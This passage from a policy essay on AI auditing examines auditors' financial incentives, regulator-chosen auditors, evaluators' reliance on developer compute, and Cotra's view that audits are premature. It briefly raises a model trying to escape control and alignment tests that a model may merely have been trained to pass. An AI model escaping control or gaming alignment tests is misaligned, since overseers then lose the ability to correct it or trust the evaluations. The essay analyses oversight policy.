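These rules don't remove the incentive to win repeat business. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from Tern-2's developer and hopes for nine more years of work. If a damning report has a 50 percent chance of ending the relationship, it costs the auditor $9 million in expected future fees, even though the developer pays this year's fee in full. Appointing auditors for a fixed term that the developer can't cut short would weaken the threat of losing that work. Brundage and colleagues also propose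 standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and an oversight body for AI auditors modelled on the PCAOB.

A regulator could go further by choosing the auditor and paying it from a fund that all large developers contribute to. Illinois could already collect such contributions, because it can charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering its act. But the regulator might be a worse judge of technical skill than the developer, and could choose a cheap auditor that misses problems.

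Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent either. Transluce takes no money for its pilot, but it relies on OpenAI for computing power, equipment and the broader access it hopes to get in 2027. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI provided the computing credits for METR's Hugging Face investigation free of charge. METR's report was unflattering to OpenAI, so there is little sign that the credits softened it. But if an evaluator can't afford an investigation without the developer's help, the developer can prevent it by withholding that help.

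### Whether audits are premature

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science is not yet advanced enough to support talk of verifying and auditing. Cotra, who works with METR but writes in a personal capacity, is mainly concerned with the risk that people lose control of AI. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape control, and good results on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to pass them. Companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to prove or disprove.

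She would rather have outside groups produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Rival companies could then copy methods that work, and scientists who don't profit from faster development could join the debate over standards. Readers could also judge whether an evaluator had done a good job, which is difficult if it publishes only a verdict.

Her argument is strong against audits that judge whether a risk is acceptable. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Two competent verifiers could reach very different estimates of Tern-2's catastrophic risk, and they could not settle the disagreement by checking the records in the file.

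This objection is weaker against audits of what a developer did, because an auditor doesn't need a science of AI control to check a plan's date, a list of runs or what the advisory group saw. Such audits would also support the evidence Cotra wants published. She accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, and checking the underlying records would let them take less on trust.

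Audits of compliance with a developer's own framework, which Illinois will require, fall between these two kinds. If the framework promises "appropriate testing", almost any test complies, and a clean audit report could reassure people without good reason. The auditor should be able to report that a promise is too vague to check. Some developers might then make precise promises and others modest ones, but readers could at least see the difference. Standards may also develop faster if audits begin before the standards are complete. Auditors examined British railway companies' accounts in the nineteenth century, long before settled accounting standards existed.
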